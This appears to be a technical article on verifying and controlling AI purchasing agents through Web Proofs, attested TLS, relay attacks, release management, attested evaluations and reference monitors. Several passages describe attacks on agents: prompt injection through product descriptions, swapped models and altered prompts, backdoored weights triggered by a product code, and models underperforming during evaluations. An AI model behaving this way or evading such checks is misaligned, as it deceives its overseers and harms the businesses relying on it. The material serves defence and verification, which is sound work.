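They built their Web Proofs with existing software called TLSNotary. Their first attempt kept one long connection open, which took about 9.8 seconds to set up for six messages and couldn't carry more than six. Their improved version opens a new connection for each message and prepares the next ones while the model is still answering. Set-up fell to about 1.5 seconds, and the system handled 32 messages. These are average times for a 500-byte request and a 1 KB reply:

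| Model | Direct call | TEE proxy | Web Proof, first message | Web Proof, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 2.29 s | 3.30 s | 7.30 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 1.97 s | 2.46 s | 6.61 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 4.68 s | 5.34 s | 8.86 s |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 s | 0.76 s | 1.33 s | 5.94 s |
| Mistral 8B | 0.90 s | 1.06 s | 1.59 s | 6.03 s |

The abstract puts the overhead at typically less than three times a direct call. That fits the first message, but by the 32nd, four of the five models took more than three times as long as a direct call, and the smallest took almost eight times as long. The overhead depends on the length of the exchange, not on the size of the model. Each request repeats the whole conversation so far, so an agent can reduce the overhead by summarising old messages.

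Grigor and colleagues tested the system on a complete agent by building VeriTrade, which makes trading decisions with Claude Haiku 4.5. It uses a TEE proxy for market data and a Web Proof for the model. Each decision took 5.8 seconds on average, compared with 4.2 seconds when the model also went through a TEE proxy. A purchasing agent placing a €5,000 order could easily wait the extra 1.6 seconds.

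#### The provider and the weights

A valid Web Proof shows that a server at a certain address sent a certain reply. The reply may name a model, but the provider wrote that name. If the provider switches to a cheaper model and keeps the old name, every signature will still verify. Grigor and colleagues assume that outside services behave as advertised. VET therefore protects the supplier from a wholesaler that lies about what the provider sent, but it doesn't protect either of them from the provider.

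Easton's provider-signed receipts have the same limit. The wholesaler can start using a Web Proof without the provider's agreement, which is a practical advantage. But if the wholesaler uses a reseller, the proof shows only that the reply came from the reseller.

The supplier also has to trust the notary, because a wholesaler with the notary's signing key could forge any conversation. Grigor and colleagues suggest dividing the notary's job among several organisations or running it inside a TEE, which made a 32-message session about 12 percent slower.

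The design doesn't yet guarantee that a proof is recent, so a wholesaler could reuse one from last week. It could also ask the model the same question ten times, get a genuine proof for each answer, and show the supplier only the answer it liked best. A time stamp would help expose old proofs, but detecting the nine withheld answers would require a complete record of the agent's requests.

### Choosing a method

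If the wholesaler rents an open-weight model, it should set the temperature to zero and recompute a random sample of answers. This takes little compute, needs no permission and tests the agent's real traffic. With a closed model, it can use fingerprints to check a reseller against the developer's API, but it has to trust the developer. Web Proofs are useful in both cases if the supplier doubts that the wholesaler is passing on the replies unchanged.

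Hardware attestation would give the supplier more direct evidence about the weights, but the provider has to offer it. Cai and colleagues measured a throughput loss of less than 3 percent on a busy server.

| Method | What the checker has to assume | Cost | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output test | The reference is genuine, and the provider doesn't treat test requests differently | Usually less than $1, plus some GPU time | A batch of answers is statistically consistent with the claimed model |
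| Fingerprint | No other model imitates the pattern | A set of test questions, with answers from the official model | The endpoint answers those questions like the claimed model |
| Activation check | The checker has the right weights | One pass over each answer, and extra data from the provider | The claimed model processed the text, though another may have written it |
| Recomputation with a known seed or zero temperature | The checker has the right weights and allows correctly for rounding | One pass over each answer it checks | Those answers fit the claimed model and settings |
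| Proof of inference | The cryptography is sound, and the commitment is to the right weights | 41–50 times the computing time with Sable | This answer follows from the committed weights, as far as the proof covers it |
| Web Proof | The notary and the provider are honest | About 15–80% more time for the first message, and 2–8 times a direct call by the 32nd | A named provider's server sent this reply |
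| Hardware attestation | The chip, its firmware and its physical surroundings are secure | About 1–40% of throughput, depending on the set-up | A machine loaded these weights and this software |

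## Checking all three in one connection

Suppose the wholesaler runs two copies of its purchasing agent. One is in a TEE in a cloud data centre and matches the release that the auditor read. The other is on an office computer, where somebody has raised the spending limit to €50,000. The office copy connects to the supplier, presents a valid certificate for the agent's name and signs the supplier's nonce correctly. When the supplier asks for an attestation quote, the office copy forwards the request to the cloud copy and sends back the quote it receives.

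The supplier now has the right identifier, a valid signature and a genuine, fresh quote with approved measurements. But the signature came from the office and the quote came from the data centre, so the supplier knows nothing about the software that is placing the order. This is a relay attack, and a nonce in the quote doesn't prevent it, because the cloud copy includes whatever nonce it receives.

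Copying a key has a similar effect. If an administrator creates the agent's key on a laptop and then loads it into the TEE, the laptop may still have a copy. A program on the laptop could then sign orders with the same key as the measured agent.

### Tying the key to the quote

The supplier needs to know that the measured machine holds the key in the certificate and is at the other end of the connection. That takes four steps:

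1. The measured program generates the key pair inside the TEE, and the private key never leaves. An auditor can confirm from the source code that the program has no way to export it.
2. The program puts a hash of the public key into the quote. Quotes have a field called report data, which software in the TEE can fill with a value of its choice. The hardware signs this value together with the measurements.
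3. The issuing service checks the quote and compares the hash with the key it has to certify. Only if they match does it sign a certificate.
4. For each new connection, the TEE produces a new quote with a value that depends on that connection.

The second step goes back to at least 2018, when *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* put the attestation information for Intel's SGX into the certificate, which avoided any change to the TLS software. *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT) Architecture* (Ritz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) also allows a long-lived identity key in a separate security module to authorise the short-lived key in the TEE. The wholesaler can then replace the agent's key at every restart without replacing its own long-lived key.

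For the fourth step, Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2026), in *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security*, propose a value called an attestation binder. They compute it with TLS's own derivation function, but in simplified form it is

binder = H(H(opening messages) || H(public key))

The supplier computes the binder from the key in the certificate and the opening messages it saw, which differ for every connection. It then compares the result with the binder in the quote.

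Suppose the opening messages hash to 48 and the cloud copy's key hashes to 35. With the toy function from the earlier examples, the binder is 7 × 48 + 35 = 371, which reduces to 71.

| What happens | Binder the supplier expects | Binder in the quote |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud copy connects directly | 71 | 71 |
| Somebody resends a quote from an older connection, whose opening messages hashed to 52 | 71 | **99** |
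| The office copy, whose key hashes to 20, forwards a quote from the cloud copy | 56 | **71** |

In the last row, the office copy gets the cloud copy to use the right opening messages, but the quote still contains the wrong key. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) describes the same mismatch when somebody forwards a quote to another endpoint, and adds that a machine that only relays encrypted traffic does no harm, because the connection still ends inside the TEE.

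The TLS software should also run inside the TEE. Sheffer and colleagues allow it to run outside, but then a compromised host could handle the connection itself and get the TEE to sign a quote for it. They therefore require the TEE to check that the binder contains a key it holds. This keeps the key safe, but the host can still read and alter the orders.

*PRA-TLS* (2026) covers a related case where one program produces the evidence and another uses the connection. Both programs derive a secret key from the machine they run on, and one has to decrypt a nonce that the other encrypted. If an attacker has relayed the request to a different machine, the keys differ and decryption fails.

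### The dispute over attested TLS

Engineers call the combination of TLS and attestation "attested TLS", and they disagree about whether to attest during the handshake or after it. WhatsApp uses TEEs to run AI features on private messages. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) found that WhatsApp's attestation reports had no protection against reuse, so an attacker who compromised one session could have shown the stolen report to other users indefinitely, from a fake server anywhere. Meta responded by adding the client's random value from the TLS handshake to every report.

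That fix stops an attacker from reusing an old report, but it may not stop a relay, in which the attacker passes the client's random value to a genuine server and gets a new report containing it. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) lists Meta's design among seven ways of tying evidence to a connection during the handshake. The researchers modelled all seven in ProVerif, a tool that searches a description of a protocol for attacks, and found a relay attack on each.

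The result led to a vulnerability notice, CVE-2026-33697, with a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. Edgeless Systems and Cocos AI, which make confidential computing software, published advisories. In September 2026, another company, Privasys, switched to attestation after the handshake.

The access an attacker needs depends on what the evidence contains. Relaying the nonce is enough if the evidence contains only a nonce. If it contains the server's public key, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet explain in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, the attacker also needs the private key, which might have been loaded from outside or leaked through a bug. The CVE notice, reproduced in PT Security's *PT-2026-28509* (2026), describes an attacker extracting the temporary TLS key and rates the attack as highly complex. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that, under its assumptions, such a leak would require a physical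 attack, so proof that a trustworthy organisation owns the machine would also help here.

Sheffer and colleagues claim that their binder prevents relaying. Sardar and colleagues dispute this because the binder depends only on public information, the opening messages and the public key. They would prefer to tie the evidence to the keys that encrypt the orders, which only the two ends of the connection know. A server can't do this during the handshake because it sends its evidence before the handshake has produced those keys.

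Much of the disagreement is about what protection should remain after a key leaks. Sheffer and colleagues assume that the key stays in the TEE and acknowledge that their design still needs formal validation. The attack paper by Sardar and colleagues is peer-reviewed but covers only servers that attest to clients. The purchasing agent is a client. A TLS client sends its certificate after the server's last handshake message, when the keys that encrypt the orders already exist, so the timing problem wouldn't apply in the same way.

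For the supplier, attesting after the handshake still looks like the safer choice, and a long connection needs later checks anyway. No standard exists yet. As of October 2026, the responsible IETF working group had adopted only a document on use cases and security goals, according to its page, *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*. All the protocol proposals were still individual drafts.

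### At issue, at connection or with every request

The supplier can benefit from attestation at three different moments:

| When the agent attests | Who checks the quote | What the supplier receives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the issuer signs or renews a certificate | The issuer | A certificate | The supplier must trust the issuer's check |
| When the agent connects | The supplier or its verifier | A quote tied to the connection | The software can change during a long connection |
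| With every request | The supplier or its verifier | A quote tied to one order | More work, and more data to store |

Kasselman and colleagues propose making the check when a certificate is issued and when it is renewed. Riskier deployments may require several independent kinds of evidence, and the result can determine which identifier the certificate contains. This arrangement suits a company that wants to control its own agents, but not a supplier that distrusts the wholesaler, because the wholesaler runs the issuing service and can certify any key.

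Attestation during connection setup fixes this, since the supplier sees the quote. But a quote can't replace the certificate. Sheffer and colleagues recommend using both, partly because with a quote alone, an attacker who finds a flaw in one type of chip could impersonate anyone.

*Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures* (Sokolov, 2026) sketches a signed record for attestation with every request. The record covers the action, the authority for it and its outcome, and can link to earlier records and to evidence from the hardware. This could help in a dispute over a large order, but few suppliers will want a new attestation quote for every small one.

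It takes less work for the agent to attest once per connection and sign every order with the attested key. The signature then ties the order to the measured machine without another quote, and it remains valid past the supplier's load balancer, where the TLS connection ends. If somebody else runs the load balancer, the quote also has to get past it. *Bridging Remote Attestation with Secure Channel Protocol Proxies* (Ritz, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2026) proposes setting up an end-to-end channel through a cooperating proxy, so that the evidence stays tied to the real endpoints.

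### The purchasing agent places an order

The agent is trying to buy packing tape for €3,200. It runs in a cloud provider's TEE, where it generated its own key at start-up. The root of its manifest is 90, as in the earlier example.

1. **Identifier lookup.** The agent connects and presents its certificate for `spiffe://wholesaler.example/agents/purchasing`. The supplier finds its record for this name, which contains the wholesaler's company number, its issuer's public key, its credit limit and a list of approved manifest roots.
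2. **Challenge.** The supplier sends a nonce. The agent signs it together with the supplier's name, and the signature verifies with the key in the certificate.
3. **Quote.** The supplier asks for a quote, and the TEE returns one with the binder for this connection. The supplier's verifier checks the chip's signature, its firmware version, the hash of the container image and the owner of the machine. The binder matches too.
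4. **Manifest comparison.** The root in the quote is 90, which is on the approved list. The supplier already knows from that manifest that the spending limit is €5,000.
5. **Authorisation.** The agent sends the signed order. It is below the agent's own limit, and the wholesaler has used €4,000 of the €10,000 a day that the supplier allows it on credit. The supplier accepts.
6. **Logged decision.** The supplier records the signed order, the identifier and instance number, the quote, the verifier's result, the time and the credit rule it applied. It sends the wholesaler a signed receipt.

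The log should include the quote itself, not only a note that the quote passed. If the supplier later learns that the verifier accepted a vulnerable firmware version, it can search the log for orders from machines that ran that version.

#### Four failures

| Failure | Identifier lookup | Signature | Quote and binder | Manifest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief has copied the agent's key | Pass | Pass | **Fail** | Not reached |
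| The office copy relays a quote | Pass | Pass | **Fail** | Not reached |
| A cloud copy runs an outdated policy | Pass | Pass | Pass | **Fail** |
| An unknown operator runs an exact copy | **Fail** | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |

If the wholesaler had loaded the key from a file, a thief who copied the file could sign the nonce. But the thief's server couldn't produce a quote with the approved measurements, because a genuine TEE would measure the thief's software.

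When the office copy relays a quote, as in the toy example, the measurements are correct but the binder is wrong. The supplier's software must therefore treat a wrong binder as a failure even when everything else in the quote is correct.

A thief who has the copied key and can also relay quotes is more dangerous. The quote would contain the right key, and a thief who controls the genuine agent's host might obtain a quote for their own connection, so all the checks could pass. Sardar and colleagues warn about essentially this case. The best defence is to generate the key inside the TEE so that there is no file to copy.

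For the outdated policy, suppose the wholesaler used to allow €8,000 per order, and somebody restores one copy of the agent from an old backup. Its name, key and quote are all valid. But the old policy file hashes to 41 instead of 26, which gives a root of 95 that is no longer on the list.

The unknown operator has its own key and trust domain, and its attestation quote would match the approved manifest. The supplier stops at the lookup because it has no record of the name. It could still sell to the operator for payment in advance.

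### How long a change can go unseen

Ritz and colleagues point out that evidence does not show the machine's state at any later time. If the supplier asks for a new quote every hour, a software change can go undetected for up to 60 minutes, or 30 on average if changes happen at random times.

Stored results lengthen this gap. Suppose a verifier issues a result at 9:00 and the supplier accepts results up to an hour old. The software changes at 9:01. The supplier accepts the old result at 10:00 and doesn't ask again until 11:00, almost two hours after the change. When a product advertises hourly attestation, its customers should ask how old the evidence can be, not just how often checks run. During this gap, the supplier's credit limit caps its loss at €10,000 a day.

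A new quote also shows a change only if something measured it. If the loader measures a new policy file and somebody restores the old file ten minutes later, the next quote will still show the change, because only a restart clears measurements from the register. If the agent's key exists only in the TEE's memory, a restart destroys the key too, and the agent needs a new certificate and a new quote. Nothing measures an instruction planted in the agent's memory, so even a quote every second wouldn't reveal it.

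In *Dynamic Attestation for AI Agent Communication*, Jiang and Wang (2025) consider long-lived connections between agents whose models, tools and policies change unpredictably. A check made when the connection opens covers less and less of what such an agent does. TLS already lets a server ask a client to authenticate again, and Sheffer and colleagues suggest including new evidence in the client's reply. TLS has no equivalent way for a client to ask a server, so Sheffer and colleagues list several options. The simplest is to close the connection and open another.

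The supplier can use this to require quotes when they matter most, for example every hour, before any order above €2,000, and whenever the wholesaler announces a new release.

### Updating and withdrawing versions

Every update gives the manifest a new root. The wholesaler restarts its three copies one after another, so if the supplier accepted only one root at a time, it would refuse orders during every update. The usual solution is for the supplier to accept both the old and new releases for a limited time.

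Here is how the wholesaler's record might look after a year, still with toy hashes:

| Release | Change | Root | Period in which the supplier accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Limit of €8,000 per order | 95 | 2 March to 1 June |
| 8 | Limit lowered to €5,000 | 90 | 1 June to 5 October |
| 9 | New model | 78 | 14 to 17 September, then withdrawn |
| 10 | New model, and a prompt that explains price units | 25 | From 28 September |

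The wholesaler sends each new root to its suppliers a few days early, with the auditor's signed statement about the release. Releases 8 and 10 overlap by a week. Releases 7 and 8 don't overlap, because release 8 was meant to stop larger orders, and during an overlap anyone who preferred the old limit could have kept using release 7. The same applies to a release that fixes a security flaw, because a long overlap, though convenient, gives an attacker more time to run the vulnerable version.

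Release 9 turned out to confuse the price of a box with the price of a pallet, so on 17 September the wholesaler withdrew it and went back to release 8. This was easy because the suppliers still accepted it. If they had already stopped accepting release 8, the wholesaler would have had no approved version to run.

How quickly a withdrawal takes effect depends on what the supplier stores. If it stores the root for each open connection, it can check that root against the new list immediately and refuse the next order without asking for another quote. If it stores only a verifier's "approved" result, it may have to wait until that result expires. The supplier should therefore ask the verifier to include the root in its result.

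An attacker could also send the supplier an old list on which release 9 is still approved. To prevent this, the wholesaler can sign each list and give it a version number and an expiry date. The supplier rejects any list with a lower number than the last one it saw.

The agent's name stays the same throughout, and the record under that name lists the releases in sequence with their dates. If a customer complains about a pallet of tape that arrived on 20 September, the supplier can find the order in its log and see that release 9 placed it. It can then check the other orders from the same three days.

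### Agent Trust Infrastructure

Few researchers have built all these checks into one system and attacked it. Viet Nguyen and Mohammad Husain of California State Polytechnic University, Pomona, have done so in a simulation. Their design, *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, divides the work among five "planes":

- Identity checks that the sender signed the request with the key behind its identifier.
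- Trust checks the certificate. Each organisation has its own certificate authority, which can vouch only for its own agents, and partners exchange their authorities' public keys. There is no common authority above them.
- Attestation compares the agent's model, tools and system prompt with the approved ones.
- Policy checks each time an agent reads from or writes to a database.
- Accountability records each permitted action in a signed, hash-chained log.

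The simulation has eight organisations that resemble universities, each with five agents for tasks such as admissions and financial aid. Nguyen and Husain wrote 14 attacks, each in five wordings, and ran each wording three times on each of five models, for a planned 75 trials per attack. The models were small or old, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. Five AI judges, four of them the same models as those under test, voted on whether each attack had been stopped.

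The experiment began with no defence and added one plane at a time. The share of attacks stopped rose from 43 percent with no defence to 49 percent after adding identity, 61 after trust, 76 after attestation and 84 after policy. The last plane, accountability, does not block attacks.

| Attack | Stopped with no defence | Stopped with all four blocking planes | Plane meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
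| Outsider without credentials | 20% | 100% | Identity |
| Unverifiable certificate | 53% | 100% | Trust |
| Compromised partner organisation | 37% | 100% | Trust |
| Expired certificate | 54% | 100% | Trust |
| Authority vouches for another organisation | 75% | 100% | Trust |
| Swapped model | 0% | 100% | Attestation |
| Tampered tool | 79% | 100% | Attestation |
| Altered system prompt | 27% | 100% | Attestation |
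| Repeated transaction | 15% | 75% | Policy |
| Unauthorised change at a partner | 15% | 71% | Policy |
| Insider exports records in bulk | 96% | 81% | Policy, in part |
| Compromised agent | 44% | 67% | None |
| Prompt injection | 51% | 52% | None |
| Two offices' private data combined | 31% | 32% | None; the log flags it |

For the expired certificate, the other organisation's certificate and the altered prompt, Nguyen and Husain measured only the baseline and the step that stops the attack, and inferred the rest. Without these three attacks, the overall figure rises from 40 to 80 percent. Results that no plane should have affected varied by 10 to 25 points between runs, so the insider's apparent success against the full system is probably noise.

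The rows that reach 100 percent confirm only that the code works, because a program that compares the running model's name with the approved one will reject a different name every time, whatever the attacker writes. The "no defence" column is more informative because the models sometimes refused an attack themselves, at very different rates. Two never stopped the prompt injection, while another stopped it 93 percent of the time. None could notice the swapped model, because the replacement simply did its job.

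The policy results show that a rule can fail when the data it needs is missing. The system recognises a repeated transaction by its number, but some models left the number out of the database entry, so the rule had nothing to match.

Normal tasks succeeded 92 percent of the time with the system and 91 percent without it. The checks took about 174 microseconds per request, which is negligible compared with the time a model call takes. But one of the policy rules forbids any change to an organisation's records at the request of another organisation. The purchasing agent's order would make such a change, so the supplier would need a more specific rule before it could accept orders.

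#### What the simulation cannot show

Nguyen and Husain couldn't test a relayed quote because they had no quotes and all eight organisations ran in one process, so no request crossed a network. They acknowledge that the system can't detect a stolen private key. Their "stolen certificate" attack uses a certificate that the supplier's side can't verify, which is closer to the unknown operator than to the copied key. Of the four failures above, the simulation therefore covers something like the outdated policy and the unknown operator, but not the two that depend on where the key is.

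The simulation also checked a different agent from the one that matters to the supplier. In the tests, the attestation plane examined the agent that received the request, not the one that sent it, as if the supplier checked its own sales agent before accepting an order. According to the paper, checks on the caller stopped the swapped model, the tampered tool and the altered prompt, but those checks exist only in a separate software package that the tests didn't use.

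In that package, the caller's own host signs the report about what the caller runs. The report can reveal an accidental change or an intruder who replaces a file, but a dishonest wholesaler could sign a false one. Nguyen and Husain suggest hardware evidence as a remedy but haven't built it. Someone can also delete the log's last entries without detection, and whoever holds an organisation's signing key could write a different history.

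### A checklist for products that claim "agent identity"

A buyer can learn a lot about a product by asking its seller:

- Does the identifier name a model, a configured agent or one running copy, and does it survive an update?
- Does the agent sign something new each time, or does it send a token that works for anyone who copies it?
- Where does the private key come from, and can the operator export it?
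- If the product includes attestation, who signs the evidence: a chip, the operator's own software or the seller?
- Does the evidence contain the agent's key, and does the product tie it to the current connection?
- Do the measurements cover the model, prompt, policy and tools, or only the container image?
- How old can the evidence be when the product accepts it, and how soon does a withdrawn version stop working?
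- Can the seller demonstrate what happens with a copied key, a relayed quote, an outdated policy and an unknown operator?

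## Deciding what a valid attestation justifies

For three days in September, release 9 of the purchasing agent confused the price of a box with the price of a pallet while passing every check. Its key was genuine, its attestation quote was fresh, and its manifest root was on the approved list. The attestation correctly showed that release 9 was running, but it was a mistake to infer from this that the agent's orders would make sense.

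That inference has three steps:

1. This exact configuration placed the order.
2. This configuration behaves acceptably on orders like this one.
3. So the order is probably acceptable.

A quote supports only step 1. The evidence for step 2 has to come from elsewhere, such as tests, an auditor's reading of the code or a long record of good orders. *Semantic Remote Attestation* (Haldar, Chandra and Franz, 2004) describes the same gap in ordinary software. Proof that a distant computer runs Outlook 5.1 doesn't show whether Outlook follows a given security policy, so the checker has to rely on the vendor's claim that it does. The paper concludes that cryptography is good at certifying entities but not behaviour.

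### Why identical hashes allow different actions

An auditor can partly close the gap for ordinary software by reading the source code. Nobody can read 70 billion weights in that way, so the auditor has to watch what the model does. Its actions depend on more than the measured files:

action = F(configuration, input, random choices)

The quote covers the configuration, but random choices alone can still change a result. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran the same compressed Llama model on three server set-ups. It gave toxic answers to 2.4, 2.0 and 1.7 percent of the prompts in one test, and scored 51.4, 52.6 and 48.6 percent in another. They attribute these small differences to random sampling.

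Inputs matter more, because the agent reads text that other people wrote. If a prompt injection in a product description makes the purchasing agent buy from one seller at any price, no measured file changes, so the next attestation quote contains the same measurements as the last one. Attestation can reveal that an attacker has replaced the approved program, but not that a prompt injection is making the approved program act for the attacker.

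Measuring the input as well as the model helps only after an attack. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) defines an attestation for a chat session that includes hashes of the model, the latest prompt, the conversation and the reply. An investigator could use it to prove which text the model had processed, but somebody would still have to recognise the attack in that text.

Known weights can also contain behaviour that no test has triggered. Someone with access to training could teach a model to favour one seller whenever a certain product code appears. A thousand test orders without that code would not reveal the bias. Schnabl and colleagues also cite research on models that intentionally underperform during evaluations. Attestation prevents an operator from testing one model and deploying another, but it doesn't prevent a single model from behaving differently in testing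 and deployment.

### Tying test results to a hash

Test results are useful to the supplier only if the agent tested is the one that places the orders. The simplest way to connect the two is for an auditor to sign a statement containing the manifest root and the score. The supplier then has to trust that the auditor tested that release and reported the score honestly.

A TEE can remove much of this trust by running the test itself. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the developer and the auditor each send encrypted files to a TEE. The TEE hashes the model, the test program and the test questions, runs the test, and produces a quote over

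H(model), H(test program), H(test questions), score

The developer doesn't have to reveal the weights, and the auditor can keep the questions secret so that the developer can't train the model on them. The quote goes into a public log. When a TEE later serves the model to users, it looks up the logged result and doesn't start if the model's hash differs from the logged one. Each reply comes with evidence that links it to the model, the prompt and the score.

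If a model is too large for the TEE, the TEE can first quantise it and attest that the smaller version came from the larger one. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the developer could then deploy the full model based on the smaller one's test results. But a common origin doesn't guarantee similar behaviour. In their experiment, the 4-bit version scored 51.4 percent on a general-knowledge test and the 16-bit version scored 58.9 percent, partly because the two versions also had different context sizes.

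They built a prototype with Llama-3.1-8B on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The enclave had no GPU, which made the tests slow and expensive:

| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Ordinary server, 4 cores | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| Ordinary server, 8 cores | $3.01 | 3.54 |
| GPU | $0.12 | 202 |

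By these prices, a test in the enclave costs about 48 times as much as one on a GPU. The paper's introduction gives 21.7 times, which matches the ratio between the ordinary four-core server and the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected GPUs that support confidential computing to reduce the overhead to about five times.

Chantasantitam and colleagues have since tested such a GPU, an Nvidia H100 attached to a TDX virtual machine. Running the full general-knowledge benchmark MMLU on Llama-3.1-8B took 7.93 minutes with attestation and 7.73 without. Across three models and two benchmarks, attestation took up between 0.1 and 11 percent of the total running time. The share was highest when the test questions were left on an ordinary disk, where the host could change them at any moment, so the system had to hash each question as it read it. The runs without attestation were also inside the TEE, so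 these figures exclude the time added by confidential computing itself.

Developers have also begun trying this with commercial models. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) reports what it calls the first live deployment. Evaluators tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without seeing its weights, and Google didn't see the questions. One set of questions was a private version of the AILuminate safety benchmark. The other, prepared with Singapore's AI safety institute, was meant to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

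The main obstacle to everyday use is that few providers offer the evidence. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that Google sells confidential virtual machines but doesn't offer attested inference for Gemini through its API, and that Anthropic and OpenAI don't document any such service. Microsoft's Azure has gone further, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), by running a model inside a TDX virtual machine and publishing a list of the approved versions of the model, runtime and system prompt.

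Without attestation, a customer has to rely on the provider's labels to tell whether the model answering them is the one that produced a published test result. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) found that some differently named models returned the same "system fingerprint", a code meant to identify the provider's set-up. It recommends attested configurations instead, but warns that large services would need a key management infrastructure that doesn't exist yet.

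### What a clean test run is worth

Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 independent test orders on release 10 and finds no bad ones. If the true rate of bad orders is p, the chance of such a clean run is

(1 − p)^1,000

The probability of a test run with no failures falls to 5 percent when the agent's failure rate, p, is about 0.3 percent. An agent with a higher rate would have failed at least once in more than 95 percent of such runs, so 0.3 percent is the 95 percent upper bound. At that rate, about 30 of 10,000 real orders would be bad. The tests can't rule out that many, though there may be none.

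The bound after n clean tests is roughly 3/n, so the auditor would need about 30,000 clean tests to bring it down to one bad order in 10,000. At 5,000 tokens per test order, those tests would cost around $180 on the GPU in the table above and $8,700 in the enclave. One failure in the original 1,000 tests would raise the bound from 0.3 to about 0.47 percent.

The supplier can apply the 0.3 percent to real orders if the configuration hasn't changed and the orders resemble the tests. Attestation shows that the configuration is the same, but not that the orders are similar. If the auditor tested orders for tape and paper, the result may not hold for cleaning chemicals with complicated safety rules. It won't hold against an attacker, because a seller who finds a product description that fools the agent can use it every time, and the rate for that seller's goods may be close to 100 percent.

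The tests also have to be independent. If the auditor wrote 100 scenarios and reworded each one ten times, an agent that fails a scenario may fail all ten versions. The 1,000 tests then provide little more evidence than 100 would, and 100 tests give a bound of 3 percent, or 300 bad orders in 10,000.

A dishonest wholesaler could repeat the test until it got a clean run. An agent with a true rate of 0.3 percent has a 5 percent chance of passing each time, so it has about an even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. Every quote from these runs would be genuine. To prevent this, the auditor could control when the test runs, or require the TEE to log the start of each attempt as well as the result.

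Each new release also needs new tests, because the old result strictly applies only to the old manifest root. An auditor may reasonably repeat only a few tests after a small change, but the supplier then relies on the auditor's opinion that the change was small.

### Attesting a property instead of exact code

A supplier that deals with hundreds of agents would have to track every release of each one. Haldar and colleagues described this problem for ordinary programs, whose users install different combinations of patches. A program with 20 optional patches has more than a million possible versions, each with its own hash. A checker only needs to establish whether the program follows certain rules, so most of the differences don't matter.

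Two proposals from 2004 therefore attest a property of the software. Haldar and colleagues run the program inside a trusted virtual machine, here a layer that executes portable code, like the one for Java. The supplier could have this layer check that a program uses only a restricted network interface, or monitor the program's inputs while it runs. The supplier could also send its own analysis code. The layer still needs an ordinary attestation by hash, but the programs running on it don't.

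*Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms* (Sadeghi and Stüble) relies on a trusted third party instead. The third party evaluates a configuration and certifies that it has a certain property, and the machine then proves that it has the property without revealing the configuration. *Property-based Remote Attestation* (Bechtold, 2005) notes that both proposals hide a machine's details from the checker, but by different methods. *A Protocol for Property-Based Attestation* (Chen, Landfermann and colleagues, 2006) later turned the idea into a specific protocol.

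| Approach | What the supplier learns | Who connects this with behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exact code | The hash of one release | The supplier, or an auditor it trusts |
| Property-based | A property, such as "never orders for more than €5,000" | A third party that has evaluated the release |
| Semantic | The result of a check on the running program | A trusted virtual machine that makes the check or enforces the rule |

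With a property-based attestation, the wholesaler could move from release 8 to release 10 without sending anyone a new root. The supplier would see only that both releases enforce the spending limit. If release 9 had the same property, the supplier couldn't tell afterwards which release had placed a strange order, so the wholesaler would need to record which release placed each order.

The method is only as reliable as the evaluation behind it. Sadeghi and Stüble admitted that working out the properties of a configuration is difficult in practice, and perhaps impossible. An auditor can check the spending limit by reading the code that compares each order with €5,000. For a property such as "resists prompt injection", the best available evidence is a test score, which has the same statistical limits described earlier.

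Chantasantitam and colleagues use "property attestation" in a more modest sense. For them, a property is a relationship between an operation, its inputs and its outputs, for example that a certain score came from running a certain test on a certain model. A TEE can reliably establish this fact about the test, but the supplier still has to decide what it implies for next week's orders.

### A policy enforcer outside the model

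The supplier can rely on the €5,000 limit much more than on the model's judgement, because a small program outside the model enforces the limit. A limit in the system prompt would be weaker. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) calls prompts a brittle last guardrail, because the same fallible model has to interpret the task and enforce its own limits.

Computer scientists call such a program a reference monitor. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes one that pauses each tool call the agent proposes and calculates the state that would result. The monitor allows the call if that state complies with the policy. Otherwise, it blocks the call, keeps the old state and gives the agent the reason.

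Because the monitor keeps a state, it can prevent the agent from splitting a €7,000 purchase in two. Suppose the wholesaler adds a limit of €5,000 per seller per day:

| Proposed order | Total for this seller if it goes ahead | Decision | Recorded total |
|---|---|---|---|
| €3,500 | €3,500 | Allow | €3,500 |
| €3,500 | €7,000 | Block | €3,500 |
| €1,200 | €4,700 | Allow | €4,700 |

This works if the monitor sees every order. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) makes the same point about checks that depend on an agent's history. The three copies of the wholesaler's agent need a shared total, because with separate counters they could together spend €15,000 with one seller in a day.

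Attesting the weights lets the supplier apply an error rate from earlier tests. Attesting the monitor gives the supplier a €5,000 limit per order that holds for every input, including untested prompts, and even if the weights have been tampered with. At the tested error rate of 0.3 percent, 30 of 10,000 orders would be bad, and the limit would cap their total value at €150,000. If a prompt injection makes every order bad, the tested error rate no longer applies, but each order is still limited to €5,000.

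For this to work, the monitor's code has to be correct, and the agent must have no other way to place an order. The simplest arrangement is for the monitor to hold the signing key, so that the model's runtime can't submit an order without going through the monitor. The quote also has to cover the monitor and its policy file.

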